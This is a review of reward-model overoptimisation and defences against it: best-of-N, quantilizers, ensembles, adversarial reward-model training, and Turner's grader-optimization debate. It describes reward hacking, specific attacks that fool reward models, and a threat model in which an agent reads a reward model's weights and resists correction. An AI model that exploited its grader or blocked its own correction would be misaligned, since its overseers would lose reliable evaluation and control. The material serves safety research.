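As the last column shows, choosing the most typical answer without any reward score worked nearly as well as the combined rule on GSM8K and better on the other two sets. So on unfamiliar problems, the penalty helped mainly by overriding a reward model that did more harm than good. These results are weaker evidence that a cautious rule can extract useful information from a reward model on new tasks.

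Using the reward model's own internal states was important. When the small network instead learned to predict a random network's output, as is usual in exploration, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 was at most 74.9% at every penalty strength.

Yu and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting with a linear true reward, caution's advantage over best-of-N grows at least as fast as √(log N). They acknowledge that the conditions are fairly strong.

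The method needs prompts but no new labels, and computing the penalty takes about as much compute as scoring the answer. It can't detect a reward model's mistakes on typical answers, and it can reject an excellent answer because few other answers resemble it.

### Why best-of-N can also be optimal

Huang and colleagues judge a selection rule by average true reward. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, instead use win rate, the chance that the selected answer is truly better than an answer sampled from the policy, counting ties as half a win. By this measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

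Average true quality depends much more than win rate on how bad the rare disasters are. In the example with flawed answers, best-of-100 has an average true quality of 1.32 and a win rate of about 83%. If the flawed answers had a quality of −300 instead of −3, the average would fall to about −27, but the win rate would stay at about 83% because a flawed answer loses almost every comparison either way.

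Sriraman and Block also measure the reward model's error differently, by the share ε of random pairs of answers that it orders wrongly (a tie in only one of the two rewards counts as half an error). They prove that in the worst case the loss in win rate compared with π* is roughly at least

$$\min_M \left\{\, M\varepsilon + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - M\right)_{+}\right] \right\}$$

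The brackets with a plus sign mean that negative values count as zero. M is the largest factor by which selection may multiply an answer's probability. A larger M lets the system imitate π* more closely, which shrinks the second term, but selection can then also multiply the reward model's errors by M. Tuned best-of-N comes close to this bound.

The papers are therefore compatible, and Block is an author of both. They agree that too large an N causes overoptimisation, and that tuned best-of-N is optimal when answers are simply right or wrong, because average reward and win rate are then equivalent. According to Sriraman and Block, tuned best-of-N mostly outperformed the pessimistic algorithm in Huang and colleagues' experiments, either by giving better answers or by needing fewer of them.

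Win rate is a sensible target for a chatbot whose users compare ordinary answers, but average reward is better if a single bad answer could do great harm.

The guarantee is of little use for typical reward models, though. The model that Gui and colleagues tested orders 82.8% of pairs correctly, so its ε is about 0.17. With M = 6, the first term already exceeds 1, which is the most any rule can lose in win rate.

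Sriraman and Block also propose a rule that doesn't get worse as N grows. It draws N answers and picks at random from the top N/M, which makes it a quantilizer with q = 1/M. They reach it from a different starting point, a penalty on raising an answer's probability more than M-fold. The rule is simpler than rejection sampling, but engineers still have to choose M.

### Averaging several reward models

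If several reward models make different mistakes, an answer that one of them scores too high may not score too high on the others. Averaging their scores reduces the error that a search can exploit. MRS.Q applies the same idea to robot control by taking the minimum over ten value functions.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much this helps. If J models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between pairs, the variance of their average error is

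$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Averaging five reward models with independent errors reduces the error variance to a fifth of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.6 of a single model's, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5. In one audit, four real models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

Disagreement between the models can't reveal the errors they share. Suppose every model gives an extra point to summaries that sound confident. The models agree perfectly, and their scores are the same as accurate models would give if confident summaries really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't distinguish these two cases. Finding a shared error requires either outside evidence, such as an exact check, or assumptions about the structure of the errors.

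They also bound the damage from search. If v is the variance of the averaged error and the error has thin tails, the winner among K candidates is worse than the best candidate by at most

$$2\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

on average. In simulations with normal errors, the actual loss never exceeded 12% of this bound, so it is very cautious.

Their test on real models used five reward models to choose among 32 answers that a small language model gave to each GSM8K problem. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of 120 test problems, although about 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. Averaging was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than using one reward model at a time (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Scoring each answer by the lowest of its five scores, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement between the models, gave 10.8%, which is not a clear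 improvement over averaging.

An ensemble multiplies the compute needed for scoring by the number of models. Afrin and Shihab cite experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues in which ensembles worked better when their members differed before reward-model training, but all the members still shared some failures.

### Training on answers that fool the reward model

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, search for a reward model's errors deliberately and then train on them. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train a language model that writes answers with a high value of

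$$R_1(y) - \lambda R_2(y)$$

where R₁ is the reward model under attack and R₂ is a second one. The answer must also score higher on R₁ than the policy's average answer. This favours answers that only the first model overrates.

The attack worked on three leading reward models. Human judges agreed that the high-scoring answer was worse in 100% of cases for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% for a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, and 79% for a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Each model had a different weakness. One gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to nonsense in the middle of long text, and the third to answers without punctuation.

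To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such answers to its training data, each paired with an ordinary answer marked as better, and retrained it from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. The model may still be vulnerable to other attacks, since KataGo learned to defeat known attackers and then lost to new ones.

In RLHF experiments with 8-billion-parameter models, the repaired reward models allowed training to continue for two to three times as many steps before quality declined. However, peak quality improved only slightly in a test with a gold reward model. Bukharin and colleagues didn't test the repaired models with best-of-N.

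They also examined when disagreement between two reward models indicates a bad answer. Disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold score for ordinary answers (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 for the adversarial answers. A penalty on disagreement may therefore mostly add noise until a search reaches unusual answers.

Two rounds of the method took 672 A100 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. The method needs no new human labels because it assumes that the adversarial answer is worse. For a model like the two Nemotron ones, that assumption would make some of the labels wrong. The method also misses any error that both reward models share.

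### Asking people about what the search finds

New human labels can correct an error that every reward model shares, and search is an efficient way to find answers worth labelling. In the example with one flawed answer in a thousand, 1,000 comparisons between random answers would include only about two flawed ones. Checking the winners of best-of-1,000 on 100 prompts would turn up about 63 flawed answers.

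Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training for this reason. But waiting for a real robot to exploit an error could be dangerous. In 2019, Reddy and colleagues proposed ReQueST, which looks for errors in simulation first. It uses a learned dynamics model to construct hypothetical behaviour, which people label before the agent acts in the real environment.

ReQueST searches for behaviour that has very high or very low predicted reward, that several reward models disagree on, or that is unlike earlier examples. Searching for high predicted reward exposes the errors that a planner would exploit, including errors the models share. Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users on a navigation task and a car-racing game. They report that it corrected reward hacking before they deployed the agent.

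Simulated users know the true reward, so these tests leave out the mistakes real people make. If people prefer a polished summary because they don't notice an invented fact, collecting more of their labels will reinforce the error. When people label simulated behavior, they also can't label a danger that the dynamics model never predicts.

### Assumptions, evidence and costs

| Remedy | Main assumption | Evidence | Cost |
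|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | The base policy rarely causes serious harm | Proof that expected harm grows by at most 1/q | Lower scores; choosing q |
| Soft best-of-N or Best-of-Poisson, tuned with HedgeTune | True reward turns at most once, and the tuning data resemble later use | Tests with an artificial fault and with gold reward models | A set of answers with true scores |
| InferenceTimePessimism | Small average error on the policy's answers, and good coverage | Proof of optimal average reward; accuracy did not fall on GSM8K | Choosing β; rare good answers get a limited boost |
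| Caution | Unfamiliar answers are more likely to have inflated scores | Smaller declines on three sets of problems up to N = 512 | A small extra network; may reject unusual good answers |
| Best-of-N with tuned N | Win rate is the right measure, or answers are simply right or wrong | Proof of near-optimal win rate | Tuning N; no protection from rare disasters |
| Ensemble of reward models | The models make different errors | Accuracy 2.8 points higher with five models than with one | Scoring every answer several times |
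| Adv-RM | A second reward model doesn't share the error | Two to three times as many useful RLHF steps | About three times the computation of ordinary RLHF |
| Human labels on search results | People can recognise the error | Simulated users in two environments for ReQueST | Human time; a dynamics model for ReQueST |

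## Should an AI be designed to look for the plan that scores highest?

Systems that use quantilizers, ensembles or new human labels still search for high-scoring plans, while engineers try to limit the harm when a score is wrong. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that a very capable AI shouldn't be designed this way, because its search would exploit errors in any grader that engineers could train.

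### The argument

Turner's example is an AI that is supposed to make as many diamonds as possible. An "actor" proposes plans, and a "grader" estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. The actor's only aim is to find the plan with the highest estimate. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With ten actions available at each step, there are 10 billion ten-step plans and 10²⁰ twenty-step plans.
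2. Any grader that engineers can train will badly overrate some of these plans.
3. An actor that wants high grades will look for overrated plans, because they can score higher than any honest plan.
4. A capable enough actor will therefore choose a plan that fools the grader over one that makes a lot of diamonds.

This claim is stronger than the optimizer's curse, because best-of-N finds overrated answers by luck, while Turner's actor has a reason to study its grader and construct answers that the grader will overrate.

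Turner argues that the common reply, that checking a plan is easier than inventing one, stops being true when the inventor knows how the checker works and designs plans to mislead it. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of equal intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter.

Current networks provide good evidence for premise 2. Bukharin and colleagues fooled three leading reward models, and new attackers kept beating KataGo after it had trained against earlier ones. FAR AI, a safety research nonprofit, describes a similar pattern in image recognition in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). After nearly a decade of research, one of the best defences could guarantee the right label for 77.8% of test images if an attacker made only tiny changes. When the permitted changes were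 three times as large, still too small for people to see, the figure fell to 54.6%. But these examples can't establish premise 2, because it covers every grader that anyone could train.

Turner also claims that choosing a simple goal doesn't help. A grader for planting flowers or moving a single strawberry would fail much as a grader for human values would, which he takes as a sign that the design is at fault. He allows one exception, a grader that gives 1 to a single fully specified plan and 0 to everything else. This grader can't be fooled, but its designers must already know the plan. His claim is about real-world plans that the designers couldn't have written themselves.

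### Using a score and wanting a high one

Turner does not object to agents that evaluate plans. You do this when you think of five things to do with your brother today and pick the one that sounds most fun. Turner uses the term "grader optimization" for making a high evaluation the aim itself, as you would if your only goal in life were to find the plan that you would rate as most fun.

He illustrates the difference with two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One child cares about working hard, while the other cares about doing whatever his mental model of his mother would rate as hard work. At first they behave alike. Then the second child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and that his model of her gives slightly better ratings to plans that keep him near the gym. Years later, when he is far more intelligent, he discovers that scribbling strange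 symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted makes the model give a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The first child has no reason to look for such a trick, because it involves no work.

The first child can still make terrible mistakes. One commenter imagined him reading about neurosurgery and asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking. Turner accepts the example but argues that the child isn't looking for errors in his own judgement, and would try to avoid them if he could reflect on how he thinks.

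Turner proposes rewarding a pretrained model when it collects diamonds, in the hope that it comes to value diamonds. A grader can supply those rewards, because his objection concerns what an agent aims at once trained, not using grades to train it.

He also sketches how such an agent might plan. It starts with a plan to do nothing, uses a learned model to generate five possible changes, and adopts the first one it predicts will lead to more diamonds. It repeats this until no suggested change helps. It can also predict the results of a way of thinking, and avoid a kind of search that would probably end in self-deception.

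The planning loop still looks for changes that raise a predicted score, though, and enough small improvements could lead it to an overrated plan. The main protection is therefore the agent's ability to foresee that a line of thought will mislead it. An intelligent agent could plausibly do this, but Turner argues for it without experimental evidence.

### Do other designs have the same gap?

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that Turner had examined the weakness of one design and left out the matching weakness of the other. In every proposal, human information about what is good has to influence which plans the AI selects, and this can fail. An AI that aims at high grades may trick the grader, while an AI with values of its own may have the wrong ones.

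Shah's example is an "almost-value-child" who values challenges that require hard work, and so enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. An AI trained to value diamonds could go wrong in the same way. If it puts a picture of diamonds in front of a camera and the trainers mistakenly reward this, it may learn to value pictures of diamonds. If they reward thoughts about pretty, transparent rocks, it may later fill the universe with clear quartz.

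Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect. A person who loves candy would still love it after losing one of the many small habits that make up that love. A grader facing a powerful search has much less room for error, because badly overrating a single plan can be enough to make the search choose it. Shah agreed about values but said that losing a habit is the wrong comparison. An AI that values quartz will pursue it with all its intelligence, and its own values will give it no reason to see this as a mistake.

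One commenter thought the grader design had an extra difficulty, a gap between the grader and the true goal, on top of the usual difficulty of instilling an aim. Shah replied that two gaps aren't necessarily worse than one, because their sizes matter. The gap between the grader and the true goal could be small if the grader was given the reasoning behind each plan, or even the AI's whole training history, along with the finished plan. The grader could also reject any plan that made the AI much more intelligent without improving the grader to match. It wouldn't have to be perfect, as long as the actor couldn't exploit its remaining errors.

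Steven Byrnes, also a safety researcher, thought Turner was really objecting to simple graders that never change, ignore signs that a plan is suspicious, and have to score an enormous range of plans. A grader that compared each plan with a billion graded patterns could lose a few of them and work much as before, so agents with values aren't the only systems that can tolerate small faults. Giving the AI its own values also doesn't remove the conflict between what the programmer meant and what the AI pursues, but only leaves the programmer out of the description. After they talked, Turner attributed much of the disagreement to unclear writing and added the example about the brother.

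The commenter Wei Dai suggested another way for a grader to protect itself. Suppose the grader is a group of enhanced people with 5,000 years to judge each plan. Dai said he would spend the first 4,999 years improving himself and his AI helpers without looking at the plan. If he still couldn't judge it safely, he would return an error. Turner replied that some plan would still get through unless the whole procedure was perfectly secure. That follows if the actor searches every possible plan, but a grader that can refuse to answer seems to be an improvement against a weaker search.

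Shah's reply is the strongest of these, because choosing between the two designs requires comparing how each can go wrong.

### Is planning too useful to give up?

Another commenter took Turner to be saying that nobody should build systems that search for high-scoring plans. That would work only if planning turned out not to be very useful, or if everyone could be persuaded to avoid it. Otherwise, researchers still have to find a way to plan safely. Dai added that an AI that stopped searching for the best plan might lose out to a competitor's AI that continued to do so.

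Turner replied that he opposes only some kinds of planning. Examining every possible plan wastes computation, first on finding plans that would fool the agent and then on resisting them. A sensible agent would never consider most of them.

Dai wasn't fully convinced, because people already plan this way and still invent cults and destructive ideologies. An AI that did as much thinking as a whole society might come across at least as many dangerous ideas. Turner attributed most such cases to other people spreading ideas to win support, but Dai thought many came from sincere attempts to answer hard questions. If Dai is right, an agent that thinks for long enough can fool itself without trying to.

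### When the feedback is perfect but expensive

A related argument, about "reward model hacking", makes several assumptions in the designers' favour. They have a perfect source of feedback, but using it at every step is impractical, so they train a reward model on a sample of that feedback and keep training it while the agent learns. The agent tries to maximise the model's score and has no hidden goal. It can also plan, meaning it can work out a high-scoring sequence of actions without having tried it.

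The reward model may still be wrong about situations unlike its training data. In an extreme case, the agent could read the model's weights, calculate which situations would score highest, and plan a route to one of them. Similarly, when researchers adjust an image until a classifier is as confident as possible that it shows a dog, the result doesn't look like a real dog.

Collecting new comparisons as the agent learns, as Christiano and colleagues did, works if the first exploit does limited damage. An agent that plans can find the exploit by searching its own predictions, and its first attempt could be catastrophic. The agent might also predict that a corrected reward model would give its plan a low score, and so have a reason to prevent the correction.

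The argument comes with several possible answers, each with a drawback:

- More capable reward models may simply become reliable enough. They would have to be reliable across all the situations that an agent could bring about, not just those close to the training data.
- A penalty on unfamiliar outcomes would block many exploits, but it would also give the agent a reason to stop the world from changing, even for the better.
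- Averaging over many possible reward functions leaves any error they share. Using the most pessimistic one amounts to another penalty on the unfamiliar.
- A policy that favours ordinary actions restrains the search, as the KL penalty does in RLHF. If the restraint is too tight, the agent becomes useless.

The limited evidence on the extreme case is mixed. Kwa and colleagues used a reward model's gradients to search for overrated text and found nothing that scored far above average. Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model to attack reward models and had much more success.

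### Which training schemes are most exposed?

Turner considers the actor's ability to fool the grader together with its incentive to do so. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates ability and incentive separately for five ways of using one AI system, the helper, to train or check another.

| Scheme | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
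|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate between AIs | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, amplified by repeated self-questioning | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The incentive is high in the first two rows because the helper's score is the training target. In scalable oversight, AI helps human judges, which makes them harder to fool, but an exploit that fools both the judges and their helpers would still earn a reward.

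Imitation only rewards the system for matching its examples, so the nearest thing to an exploit is copying them too closely. But performance levels off at about the human level. Amplified imitation aims to exceed that level by letting a model question copies of itself. The model has information about its own weaknesses that it could use to exploit the copies, but it isn't rewarded for asking questions that make them fail.

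An auditing tool gives no training signal, but a laboratory is unlikely to scrap an expensive system after one failed check. If the laboratory adjusts the training and tries again, the system gets several chances to pass without having improved.

These ratings are FAR AI's subjective judgements. In the same analysis, FAR AI estimates a 20% chance that researchers will make AI systems secure against catastrophic exploits before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they will do so afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never will.

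### Unlimited search and search within a policy

Premise 1 matters most for a search that examines every plan. Suppose there are 10^20 possible twenty-step plans, and the grader wrongly gives a high score to one in a trillion. An exhaustive search will find all 100 million of these bad plans, while a planner that draws 1,000 plans at random has only about a one-in-a-billion chance of drawing one. If the search is confined to a learned policy, the risk depends on how often the policy proposes bad plans and hardly at all on how many exist.

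The size of the grader's errors matters too. RLHF with a KL penalty of weight λ aims for a policy that gives plan x the probability

$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\lambda}$$

where π₀ is the original policy and r is the score. Let λ be 1, let ordinary plans score 0, and let the original policy propose a fooling plan one time in a trillion. If fooling plans score 20, the new policy proposes one about 0.05% of the time. If they score 30, it does so 91% of the time. A policy can therefore protect a search from rare errors, but not from errors of unlimited size.

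Premise 2 also holds for a confined search, though the consequences are less harmful there. But it fails where an exact check exists. AlphaProof searches extensively for proofs that nobody could have written down in advance, and Lean still rejects the invalid ones. Turner's argument is about plans in the real world, where no such check exists.

Whether Premise 3 holds depends on the policy. A language model that drafts sixteen summaries need not aim for a high score from the reward model that ranks them. But if engineers then train it on the winners, it will propose overrated summaries more often, and the confinement will weaken with every round. A policy that understood its grader and aimed for a high score could write a misleading plan on its first attempt, without any search. Shah similarly argued that limiting an agent to comparing two or three plans offers no safety unless the plans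 come from a trustworthy source.
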